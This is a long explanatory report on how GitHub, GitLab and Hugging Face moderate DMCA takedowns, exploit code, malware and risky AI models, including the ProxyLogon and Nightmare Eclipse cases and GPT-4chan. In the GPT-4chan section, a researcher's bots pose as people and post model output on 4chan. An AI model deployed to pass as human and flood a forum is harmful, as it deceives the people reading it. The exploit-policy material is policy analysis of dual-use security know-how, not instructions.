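GitHub counted 63 circumvention claims in 2020 and 645 in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Much of the increase came after GitHub added questions about circumvention to its copyright complaint form on 29 September 2021, so that it could send such claims to the right reviewers. TorrentFreak misdates this change to 2022, when the yearly total jumped.

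More complainants then alleged circumvention. The average rose from about 2 notices a month to about 30, and the yearly total rose from 92 in 2021 to 365 in 2022 and 406 in 2023. GitHub had expected this increase, and shortly before the change it began to mark the notices it processed for other reasons, which accounted for most of the growth. The number of notices GitHub acted on because of circumvention stayed about the same until the end of 2023.

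The new form does not explain the later rise, from 406 claims in 2023 to 645 in 2025. GitHub attributes the 2025 record to "a few very large takedowns". This is puzzling because these figures count notices, and a notice against 5,000 forks should count only once. The explanation makes more sense for the number of repositories affected.

In 2025 GitHub processed 2,661 takedown notices of all kinds, about a third more than the year before. They affected 47,228 repositories, an increase of 52%. August and November accounted for nearly half of those repositories. A single notice in August covered 9,225 repositories, more than three quarters of that month's total.

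In the first half of 2024, the number of projects removed was similarly out of proportion to the number of notices. GitHub took down 18,472 projects, almost three times as many as in the previous six months, although notices rose only from 964 to 1,041. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes this largely to one takedown. The date and size suggest that this was Nintendo's notice about Yuzu.

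These jumps come from GitHub's treatment of fork networks. If a network has more than 100 repositories, and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub can apply one notice to all of them. GitHub did this after the Claude Code leak in 2026. A fork that nobody has ever changed or run counts as much as the original. The totals therefore partly measure how many people forked a popular project, as GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) explained.

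In November 2026, one notice affected more than twice as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined. It concerned Wand-Enhancer, another program that unlocks the paid features of WeMod's app, now called Wand. Web Sheriff, an anti-piracy firm acting for WeMod, named four files, alleged both infringement and circumvention, and stated that all or most of the forks also infringed.

The network had about 102,000 repositories, probably because the developer published no ready-to-run version and told users to build their own in a fork. GitHub processed the notice against all of them. GitHub's explanation cited copyright and its own ban on software that bypasses licence-key checks, but not the circumvention claim. The developer deleted the four files and kept the main repository online, but at least some of the older forks stayed disabled.

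Take-Two Interactive, the publisher of the *Grand Theft Auto* games, also sent notices that month. The new game in the series came out on 19 November for consoles only, and programmers soon began trying to run it on PCs. On 24 November GitHub removed one such project, Leonida, with a network of 3,007 repositories. Take-Two said that the project used protected parts of the game, and that having users supply the game files did not resolve its objection.

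*GTA 6 and the Weaponization of Copyright* (Mubelotix, 2026) gives a total of about 10,100 repositories, including those covered by three more notices on 1 December. Mubelotix lost a fork in one of those networks, but had never written, compiled or run any of its code.

Few people contest removals. In 2024, complainants withdrew or developers disputed 41 notices, and 103 repositories stayed online as a result, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Most notices may be sound, but the owner of an unused fork also has little reason to take on the legal risk of a counter-notice.

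A removal also may not last. ALPA, a French rights holders' group, had GitHub remove copies of the code behind a pirate streaming site in four rounds, most recently 38 forks in November 2026. Van der Sar reports in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* that a new copy was still online afterwards.

### Cox v. Sony

Hosts follow these procedures largely because they fear liability for what their users do. On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, notices about customers who were sharing pirated music, and Cox kept many of those customers connected. In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out that sum but upheld part of the verdict.

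The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is not liable for infringement merely because it provides internet service to people who may infringe. GitHub had joined Microsoft (its owner), Google and others in a brief supporting this result, and summarised the new standard as "conscious, culpable conduct, not mere awareness". GitHub says it receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices alongside the hundreds it acts on each month. If awareness alone created liability, GitHub's safest course would be to comply with nearly all of them.

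The ruling makes refusing a doubtful notice less risky for a host. Before, a host that refused one gave up the safe harbour for that material and could face a claim for knowingly helping the infringer. Now the copyright owner also has to show more than knowledge. The decision may also help with repeat infringers, whose accounts some platforms close automatically after three notices. GitHub reviews cases individually, because a developer who forks many popular projects can collect several notices without doing anything seriously wrong.

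The ruling gives a code host only limited help. Cox only carried its customers' traffic, whereas GitHub stores the disputed files and can delete them, so a court could treat GitHub's refusal to act more harshly. The case was also about liability for other people's infringement, while Section 1201 applies directly to anyone who offers or provides a circumvention tool to the public. A record company with a claim like the RIAA's could argue that GitHub itself was providing youtube-dl, and *Cox* would not clearly resolve that claim.

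Keeping the safe harbour also still costs a host less than defending a lawsuit it expects to win. GitHub disabled the Wand-Enhancer network eight months after the decision. In its notice, Web Sheriff had warned of legal proceedings against the "pirates" and everyone who helped them, including GitHub by name. Van der Sar found no sign of a federal lawsuit.

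## GitHub's 2021 rules on exploits and malware

GitHub modelled its deepfake rule on an older one about exploits and malware. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, often to get into a computer or gain more control over it. Malware is software made to do harm. GitHub rewrote the older rule in 2021, after it had used its own policies to remove a researcher's exploit for a Microsoft product. Critics suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its parent company.

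### The ProxyLogon removal

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four flaws in Exchange, its email server software, to break into companies' servers. The flaws were zero-days, meaning attackers knew of them before Microsoft had a fix. Microsoft urged customers to install its patches at once, but other groups soon began exploiting the flaws too. Attackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide, according to reports by Wired and the security journalist Brian Krebs that Vice cited. One of the four flaws became known as ProxyLogon.

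On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a proof-of-concept exploit that combined two of the flaws. Researchers write such code to show that attackers can use a flaw to break in. Jang put his in a GitHub gist, a page for sharing short pieces of code, and linked to it from an article in Vietnamese. GitHub disabled the gist within hours. A spokesperson acknowledged that exploit code has educational and research value, but said this code was for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting.

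Jang told Vice that he didn't mind the removal. He had wanted to warn people to patch their servers "before everything go burning". His code didn't run as posted, although three researchers told the news site The Record that it worked after some adjustments.

Security researchers accused GitHub of inconsistent standards and Microsoft of meddling out of self-interest, according to a news report reposted by Vumetric (2021). GitHub had long hosted exploit code, including Metasploit, a large collection that security firms use to test their clients' networks. Dave Kennedy, a security consultant, pointed out that Microsoft had already patched the flaw. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, replied that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched and that releasing a complete exploit was reckless. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit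 Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* quotes Hutchins, who also doubted that Microsoft had played any part in the removal.

The charge against Microsoft rested mostly on its ownership of GitHub. The reason GitHub gave would have applied equally to an exploit for another company's server. But the suspicion was hard to dispel because GitHub's policy, as CyberScoop reported, banned "active" exploits. That could mean either exploits that work or exploits for flaws that attackers are already using. Under the first meaning, GitHub should have removed most of Metasploit.

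The removal also did little to limit access. According to Malwarebytes (2021), Jang's code stayed up on GitLab and elsewhere, and another exploit that needed only slight changes was soon circulating. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that GitHub had prevented defenders from analysing the exploit while attackers carried on. It also called it foolish to think that the removal had put the code out of everyone's reach. These complaints conflict, because if attackers could still find the code on GitLab, defenders could too.

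### From the draft to the final text

On 29 April 2021 GitHub proposed new wording for its rules and invited comments in a pull request. In the announcement, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), GitHub's chief security officer, Mike Hanley, distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would ban, from "at-rest code in support of security research", which it would welcome. At-rest code sits in a repository for people to read and try out. The same code becomes part of an attack if criminals' malware downloads it from GitHub onto victims' computers.

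The distinction did not reassure everyone, and Hanley had to clarify several points the next day. The comment period ran until 1 June, and GitHub merged a revised text on 4 June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* describes the changes.

The main objection was that the policy's broad language could make legitimate research look unwelcome. GitHub conceded that people could read it as "hostile toward projects with dual-use", and in the final text it explicitly permits such projects and presumes good intentions. GitHub also narrowed its power to intervene. Its April announcement referred to "actively harmful content" in general, but the final text limits the ban to content connected with unlawful attacks and lists the kinds of technical harm that count.

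GitHub also wrote the right of appeal into the rule itself, so that researchers would not have to look for it elsewhere. It suggested that developers give a contact address for complaints in a file named SECURITY.md. A company worried about an exploit can then write to its author first, though it can still go straight to GitHub.

PortSwigger's *GitHub changes policy to welcome proof of concept exploits* reported that GitHub would allow and even encourage researchers to post exploits, but could withdraw that permission if somebody misused the code.

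### What the rule allows and what it bans

Under the rule, GitHub supports posting content "used for research into vulnerabilities, malware, or exploits" because it believes publishing such content benefits the security community overall. Legitimate research can include working exploits and samples of real malware posted for others to study, as well as harmless demonstrations.

GitHub assumes "positive intention and use" when someone posts an exploit. A moderator usually can't tell from the file who will run it, since an attacker and a paid security tester may need the same one. Because of this assumption, a student with no employer or reputation can post an exploit without first proving that the work is research. GitHub recommends a disclaimer describing any potentially harmful content, but does not require one.

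The ban covers using GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". GitHub's examples are delivering malicious programs to victims, organising denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a website with traffic), and running command-and-control servers (which send orders to infected computers). Because the ban is limited to "unlawful" attacks, it can allow tests that a network's owner has agreed to. The word "direct" suggests that publishing an exploit does not by itself break the rule, even if a criminal later learns from it.

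GitHub defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. This list does not clearly include theft of information. Security professionals often count leaks as "data loss", but copying a company's email leaves the original in place. The ambiguity is surprising because the Exchange attackers were breaking into email servers.

The definition ends by exempting anything that had a dual-use purpose before the abuse, which would probably protect inbox-helper. The wording is muddled because GitHub applies the exemption to harms such as downtime, which don't have a purpose, but it presumably means the purpose of the content. GitHub has a separate, milder procedure for legitimate tools that criminals have adopted.

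### When criminals use a legitimate tool

The procedure applies in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when an ongoing attack uses GitHub as a content delivery network, which supplies files quickly to many computers. Criminals like GitHub for this because it is free and reliable, and few companies block it.

GitHub usually begins its response to a cyberattack by requiring a login to access the project involved. This is meant to block automatic downloads. Malware on a victim's computer normally requests a file from a fixed address without logging in, and that request now fails. Anyone can open an account, so researchers can still log in and keep working.

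If a login barrier isn't possible, GitHub may disable or remove the project as a last resort. It tries to contact the owner about any restriction, and the owner can appeal. Restrictions are temporary where feasible and cover only the copy that attackers are using. GitHub says they are not meant to permanently remove the content or its other copies from the site. By contrast, a copyright notice against a fork network can disable thousands of copies that nobody has used.

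GitHub gives gists as an example of content it can't put behind a login, so if Jang posted the same code the same way today, GitHub could restrict it only by removing it. It is much less clear that GitHub would have grounds to do so. In 2021 an ongoing attack on the flaw was enough, but the current rules also require the attack to be using GitHub. Attackers were exploiting the flaw before Jang published anything, and GitHub's statement did not say that they were downloading his copy.

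GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently. Developers' computers install these packages automatically, often as parts of other programs. GitHub regards npm as a place for installing and running code, "and not for research", so a researcher has a much weaker case for posting live malware there.

### Three hypothetical repositories

*lockcheck* is an exploit for an office door-lock system. A student found the flaw, the manufacturer released a patch last month, and the README explains both. GitHub would leave it up. It would probably leave it up even if there were no patch, because the rule doesn't mention patches. If a thief used a clone of lockcheck to break into an office, the original would still have had a research purpose before the break-in.

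*portsweep* helps administrators find vulnerable machines on their own networks. A criminal gang writes malware that downloads portsweep from its GitHub repository onto each computer it infects, thousands of times a day. GitHub would put the repository behind a login and write to the owner, who has done nothing wrong. If the gang switched its malware to a fork, GitHub would have to restrict that too. Once the attack was over, GitHub should remove the login requirement.

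*quickinvoice* is advertised as a free invoicing program, but it locks the files of anyone who installs it and displays a demand for money. GitHub would remove the repository and probably suspend the account. Adding "for research only" to the README would not prevent this, since the page offers the program to people who want to send invoices.

Quickinvoice is the easy case under the rules, but GitHub can be slow to deal with such repositories. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes copies of genuine projects, with their full histories, to which someone had added a link to a malicious download. Orchid reported two of them to GitHub, which took about six weeks to remove them. The 10,000 repositories came from different accounts and were not forks, so GitHub could not have found them by following links between copies, but they shared a pattern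 that let Orchid, working alone, find them with a script.

*Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026) describes a similar experience. On 31 August a customer told Successful Software's developer about a repository that imitated his data-processing program, including its name and logo. He reported it the same day. A colleague scanned the download and got a long list of malware warnings, but the repository was still up on 24 September. Both accounts come from frustrated people whose reports GitHub had left waiting, so they can't show how long GitHub usually takes, but they suggest that a clear rule doesn't help much when reports sit in a queue.

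### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Hutchins argued that publication helps attackers while many servers are unpatched. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and designed Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report bugs, argued in 2021 that exploit code can give organisations the incentive they need to patch. Researchers have collected data on some of the points in dispute.

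Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of the files on 11 million computers for attacks that began before the flaw was publicly known. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked this way, for about ten months on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The data don't show whether exploit code caused the increase, because disclosure often brings a description of the flaw, a patch that attackers can examine and sometimes an exploit, all within a few days. The 18 flaws may also not be typical, since somebody had already thought them worth attacking.

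Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) made a closer comparison in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, using records of attempted attacks on fully disclosed flaws and on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Since the people who find flaws choose how to disclose them, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy the flaws were to exploit.

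There is also evidence that disclosure helps. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This supports publishing when a company is slow to release a patch. It gives little support for publishing in the ProxyLogon case, where a patch already existed and customers were slow to install it.

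None of these studies tested what happens when a host removes an exploit. The effect of the ProxyLogon removal is also unclear, because the attacks were already enormous and the code was still available on GitLab. If publication mostly makes attacks happen sooner, as Mitra and Ransbotham's results suggest, even a short delay might help, provided that people use the time to patch. That would favour temporary restrictions like GitHub's over permanent ones. But the studies are old, and AI tools can now find flaws and write exploits themselves, which probably makes any single published exploit less important to an attacker.

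### GitLab's rule

GitLab also prohibits using its site to deliver malicious programs or as attack infrastructure. Its allowance for research is narrower than GitHub's. GitLab treats research as an exception to its ban on malware, and the project has to meet these conditions:

- its description clearly states the purpose and the author;
- the README gives details that GitLab's security staff can check independently, such as a link to an article about the work;
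- any malicious files are in password-protected archives, with the password written where visitors can find it.

Anyone can open a malware archive whose password is published, but the password makes it hard to run the malware by accident, and a simple automatic download would fetch only the locked archive. GitLab asks for protection from the start, while GitHub puts up its login barrier after criminals have begun to misuse a project.

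When a user writes no README, GitHub still presumes good intent, but the user has not met GitLab's conditions. Lockcheck would probably meet them if the student linked to a write-up, while an anonymous exploit with no explanation could fail even if a serious researcher had posted it.

GitLab's rules are less precise about exploits than GitHub's. They define malware as software designed and distributed with the intention of causing damage, which describes quickinvoice well but is a poor fit for a proof of concept. They have no equivalent of GitHub's definition of technical harms or GitHub's sequence of steps for widespread abuse. Users can ask support to reinstate a blocked account. GitLab may delete abusive accounts and their projects after twelve months, and sometimes sooner and without notice.

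In 2021, GitHub removed the ProxyLogon exploit before adopting a written rule that was looser than GitLab's, while GitLab still hosted a copy. Five years later, both hosts acted against the same researcher within a week of each other.

### Nightmare Eclipse

In April 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing working exploits on GitHub for unpatched Windows flaws. The researcher claimed that Microsoft had deleted the account used to report bugs, withheld payments and removed a credit from at least one security notice. These claims are unverified, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*, though other security professionals have made similar complaints about Microsoft.

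By late May there were six exploits. Microsoft confirmed in its notices that attackers had used the three from April in break-ins. The first attacks came as early as 10 April, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026). When The Record's article appeared, the three exploits from May still had no patches, but nobody had confirmed any attacks with them.

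GitHub removed the researcher's account around 23 May. It did not specify its reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*. The researcher blamed Microsoft, complaining in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that it had flagged the GitHub account and wiped it from public view "just like that". The researcher put all six exploits on GitLab, which suspended the new account on 26 May. Notebookcheck (2026) gives GitLab's reason as hosting "weaponized zero-day exploit code".

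*A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft's blog post about the releases, doesn't mention the ban. It says that putting exploit code for unpatched flaws into the hands of bad actors is "never justifiable". Microsoft wants researchers to tell the software's maker first and to publish only after there has been time for a fix, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. GitHub's written policy on exploits doesn't require this, so a researcher could follow it and still do something that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, considers unjustifiable.

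The ban is difficult to explain from the rule alone. Attackers did abuse the tools, but they first got into companies' networks with stolen passwords and then disguised the tools under new file names, such as FunnyApp.exe. This suggests that they used their own copies and did not need GitHub to deliver them. GitHub removed the whole account, but even for widespread abuse, the rule provides for restricting particular content, usually by requiring a login and preferably only temporarily.

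GitHub may have had other grounds for the ban. Its presumption of good intent can be overturned, and this researcher had declared a "determination against Microsoft" and promised a release on 14 July that would leave the company's "bones" shattered. GitHub's general policies also give it full discretion over accounts. GitLab, which has no stake in Windows, banned the researcher three days later, so a platform could have reasons for a ban other than protecting Microsoft. GitHub may still have had that motive, and its decision would be much easier to judge if it had published a reason.

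Tom's Hardware also argued that the ban did nothing for security because the code was already public. Moussouris saw a larger danger in software companies threatening researchers over unwelcome disclosures, which she said drives them towards silence. Publishing a zero-day wasn't ideal, she wrote, but "non-disclosure is far worse". A researcher who stays silent leaves the flaw in place for anyone else who finds it. An analyst quoted in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Dispute with Security Researcher Escalates as Sides Trade Threats* (2026) said that coordinated disclosure survives only as long as companies handle reports in good faith and fully fix the flaws. According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft eventually patched most of the flaws, but some fixes came only after attackers had used the exploits heavily.

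Other users have complained of suspensions since then, and the malware archive vx-underground reported another ban in October 2026. The fullest account of an earlier ban is *surviving GITHUB, MICROSOFT, and ANATEL repression without a cent*, by a Brazilian user, Extencil (2026). GitHub suspended Extencil's account on 8 June, moments after Extencil forked a well-known repository of security techniques. Extencil had once published an exploit and believes that an automated system was picking out people who looked like exploit publishers. GitHub's support team instead told users who asked about their restrictions that it was investigating suspicious activity and account hijacking, and had restricted accounts "out of an abundance of caution".

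Extencil is openly hostile to GitHub. The speed of the suspension suggests the decision was probably automated, but doesn't show what triggered it. GitHub had good reason to be nervous, because in May intruders had copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious add-on. If the concern was hijacking, the suspensions had nothing to do with the exploit rule. A researcher suspended by mistake still loses access to the account while waiting for a review.

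Nightmare Eclipse continued to publish exploits after losing both accounts. On 7 September, Arghire (2026) reported three more in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*, so the targets now included the company that is buying Hugging Face. Two weeks later, the researcher released another exploit for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. By then the researcher had revealed their identity as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*.

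## GPT-4chan in 2022 and restricted access on Hugging Face

In June 2022 Hugging Face had to decide what to do about GPT-4chan, a language model that imitated a forum known for hateful posts. Hugging Face had no content policy at the time and no tool for limiting who could download a model. Moderators can usually work out what an exploit on GitHub does by reading its code, but a model's weights are just numbers, so they have to run the model or trust its maker's description.

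Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by further training (fine-tuning) GPT-J, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. He used a published collection of more than 130 million posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts covered three and a half years, and many were racist, antisemitic or misogynist.

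He then had bots pose as people and post the model's output on /pol/. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient (2022). The board's users were confused at first but soon identified the bots by how much they posted.

On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the experiment. He had also put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or run it on the company's machines through a widget, a text box on the model's page. He did not release the code for the bots. His model card (the documentation that accompanies a model) warned of offensive output and strongly recommended against using the model in the real world without strict limits. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. An employee later said that the company had been working on a way to restrict access but it wasn't ready, and that the company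 probably should have asked him to wait.

### The argument over unique harm

Much of the dispute took place in a public thread on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model publish 30,000 posts unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with building and testing such a model, but objected to letting anyone download it. She wanted Hugging Face to copy medical research, where people who want sensitive data must describe their project and sign an agreement. One medical dataset also requires them to pass a course in research ethics.

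Kilcher asked her for a concrete case of harm that was "unique to gpt-4chan". He argued that people could do the same things with GPT-J, the older GPT-2 or "a simple database of swear words", all freely available. Elsewhere, he said that most websites would block bots like his, as 4chan eventually had.

The Gradient replied that the model saved work for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot. The project had taken about three months, but others could download the finished model with one click and use it without the fine-tuning that GPT-J needed. Kilcher had a point, though, about the consequences of his critics' argument, because GPT-J and the collection of posts were both public. A host that removed every model someone could turn into GPT-4chan would have to remove GPT-J too. The host would remove almost nothing if it targeted only models that enabled harm nothing else could.

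Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the thread three days after the release. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model up, provided that Kilcher warned clearly about its problems and the widget was removed. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study places like 4chan, whose posts sometimes end up in the training data of other models.

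He also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. This was a weak argument for keeping the model. The Gradient pointed out that all the models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the fine-tuning had probably just made GPT-4chan's answers more random.

Other commenters said the widget was the wrong thing to remove, because it produced one reply at a time, while someone with the weights could generate thousands of posts. Hugging Face rushed out its new gating feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan, but soon blocked downloads altogether. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the company said it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research.

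By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times. The Gradient asserted that they were clearly not all academics, which is likely, but nobody had collected their names. When one researcher complained in the thread about being locked out, a user called Aspie96 posted links to a full copy, with the small files on GitHub and the weights on the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library.

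### Content and tools

Gorwa and Veale use GPT-4chan to explain why models are harder to moderate than posts. A post can distress the people who see it, and a model can keep producing such posts for as long as someone runs it. They argue that a host has to treat a model as both content and a tool.

A model is partly content because it can memorise what it was trained on. Researchers found that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal text, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that text. A model can also combine scattered facts into something that appeared nowhere in its training data, such as a profile of a private person. The host usually can't see the training data, so it may learn of either problem only after people start using the model.

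As a tool, a model can have many uses, and a host can judge it by any of these:

- **Intended use:** what the developer made it for. This is the easiest to check, because the developer normally describes it in the model card. But Kilcher presented his model as research and rejected the charge that he had designed it to produce harmful content.
- **Realised use:** what people have done with it. Kilcher's bots were clear evidence, and he had published it himself. Normally the host would have to find out what was happening on other sites.
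- **Potential use:** what people could do with it. This requires the host to predict misuse, and it can count against almost any capable model.

Gorwa and Veale compare these tests to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability, under which a person is responsible regardless of fault. Hugging Face imposed the final block because of how GPT-4chan might be used, since it could not be sure that the next person to download the model would be a researcher.

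Gorwa and Veale also doubted that a company could keep debating hard cases in public as its site grew. Hugging Face had about 300,000 models in August 2023 and has roughly ten times as many now. They suggested that hosts search model descriptions for suspicious keywords, train software to flag models for review, and hire staff to look for dangerous ones.

### How Hugging Face wrote its policy

Hugging Face could already block GPT-4chan under its first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, which let it remove anything "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern". The terms gave almost no guidance on what counted as a concern, beyond unlawful or misleading content and violations of other people's rights. The notice that replaced the download link listed possible misuses of the model, such as harassment and spam, but did not name a rule that Kilcher had broken by uploading it.

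Hugging Face then introduced a content policy in August 2022. It set rules for comments and discussions, defined as "human" content. For models and datasets, it provided only for public discussion and feedback, so it would not have settled the argument about GPT-4chan.

Hugging Face dropped that distinction in June 2023 and adopted one list of restricted content for everything on the site. It would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company had made consent a core value, covering both what visitors see and how models represent people. Hugging Face could therefore object directly to the lack of consent in tools like DeepNude, which GitHub had removed as obscene.

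Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, lists the company's options when users flag a model as high-risk. It could show the model less prominently, ask the owner to turn on gating or make the model private, or disable access. A user's report opens a public discussion on the model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The owner can answer the complaint there, but anyone who reads the discussion also learns that the model may soon disappear. In the GPT-4chan thread, one user was glad to have got the model running in time.

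### What the policy covers now

ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded the same content policy from August to October 2026. Its restricted categories include:

- sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used for harassment or made without consent;
- hate speech, harassment, terrorist content and the glorification of violence;
- other people's private information, and material that infringes intellectual property;
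- content designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorised access to systems or devices;
- content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code";
- abuse of Hugging Face's own service, such as mining cryptocurrency on it.

Today, GPT-4chan would probably fall under the ban on hate speech described in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Hugging Face might still have to decide whether a model that produces hate speech for researchers is "promoting" it.

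Hugging Face's two computer security rules, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, are shorter and stricter than GitHub's. They contain no exception for research and no presumption of good intent. The phrase "attempts to generate" is more sensibly read as covering only models made to write malware, because many ordinary coding models can do so on request and a ban on all of them would cover a large part of the site. Even on that reading, the rules make no allowance for an honest security tester, who might fine-tune a model to write exploits and could use the result only by gaining access to systems. GitHub would ask whether the tester's project directly supported unlawful attacks, but Hugging Face's wording doesn't contain that test.

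When Gorwa and Veale wrote, hosts like Hugging Face decided such matters with little legal guidance, but regulators have since become more involved. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), called these hosts "gatekeepers" of powerful models. It reported that Australians had used models from Hugging Face to create child sexual exploitation material, and that the company had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance.

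Before uploading anything, users must now take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate such material or pro-terror material. Most moderation, by contrast, begins with a complaint. A developer could, for example, remove pictures of children from the training data of a model that makes pornography. The clause doesn't define which steps are appropriate, and Hugging Face can't easily see which ones a developer took. eSafety described the duty as applying to all account holders, although ConductAtlas labels it as a rule for Australian users. The policy is still dated 10 April 2025, seven months before eSafety announced the change, so the date doesn't reliably show when the text last changed.

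Hugging Face may also act on content not on its restricted list "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning", according to the clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. This lets the company deal with a new kind of model before it has written a rule, as it had to with GPT-4chan, but it also makes the company's decisions harder to predict.

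In 2023, Hugging Face removed models that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. One of the company's founders cited the underlying voice software's licence, which banned political uses, and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Gorwa and Veale noted that by enforcing such a licence, Hugging Face took on the job of deciding what counts as political. Hugging Face has continued to enforce the consent rule unevenly, and 404 Media counted 5,000 models of real people on the site in 2025.

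After a report, Hugging Face can ask the owner for changes, lower the content's ranking, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, disable access, restrict interactions or close the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* lists these measures. An owner who disagrees can email the legal department with arguments and evidence. The company promises to review the complaint but sets no deadline. The owner can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under the EU's Digital Services Act.

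### How gating works

Suppose the developer of the model that inbox-helper uses wants to know who downloads the model. Models on Hugging Face are open by default, so the developer turns on access requests in the model's settings, as described in Hugging Face's *Gated models*. Anyone who wants the files must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer.

The developer can also ask for details such as a company name, a country or the intended use, and can add conditions that users accept by ticking a box. Hugging Face's sample form includes a promise not to conduct experiments that harm human subjects. Gorwa and Veale point out that an explicit agreement like this is generally easier to enforce as a contract than terms merely posted on a page.

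By default, approval is automatic, so visitors get the files as soon as they submit the form. If the developer chooses manual approval, each request stays pending until the developer accepts or rejects it. A visitor who is rejected can't ask again. Developers can also write a program to decide for them. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, people applied on Meta's own website, and Meta gave Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses.

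People can request access only in a browser, but inbox-helper downloads its model automatically. After getting approval, its user creates an access token, a secret string of characters that identifies the account, and gives it to the program, which sends it with the download request. If the account has access, the download starts. Otherwise, the server returns an error. A token can't provide access that the account lacks. In the forum thread *Cannot download models*, one user had a token with every permission enabled but couldn't download Meta's Llama 3.1 because the model's owners had rejected the user's access request.

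The developer can withdraw access at any time without notice, even from someone who was approved automatically. Rejecting a user bars that person for good. Cancelling an approval sends the request back to the pending list. A reset makes the user accept the conditions and apply again, which is useful if the conditions have changed. The developer can also download a list of everyone who has asked for access, with names, email addresses and dates.

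Organisations on a paid plan can gate a collection of models so that users request access to all of them at once, according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*. Approval also covers models that the organisation adds to the collection later.

### Who judges the requests

Hugging Face provides the gating system, but each model's developer decides who gets access. According to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta's staff judge requests for Llama and Hugging Face doesn't intervene. Developers can give a reason for a rejection but don't have to. Hugging Face's guide to gating sets no criteria for developers' decisions and includes no figures on how many models are gated or how many requests are rejected.

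Hugging Face's gating falls far short of what Oakden-Rayner asked for. In the medical system she described, the people who hold the data check what each applicant plans to do with it. On Hugging Face, the developer can approve everyone automatically. Under the current system, Kilcher would have judged requests for GPT-4chan himself, and he didn't think public access was dangerous. Gating works better when the developer wants to restrict the model, as Meta did.

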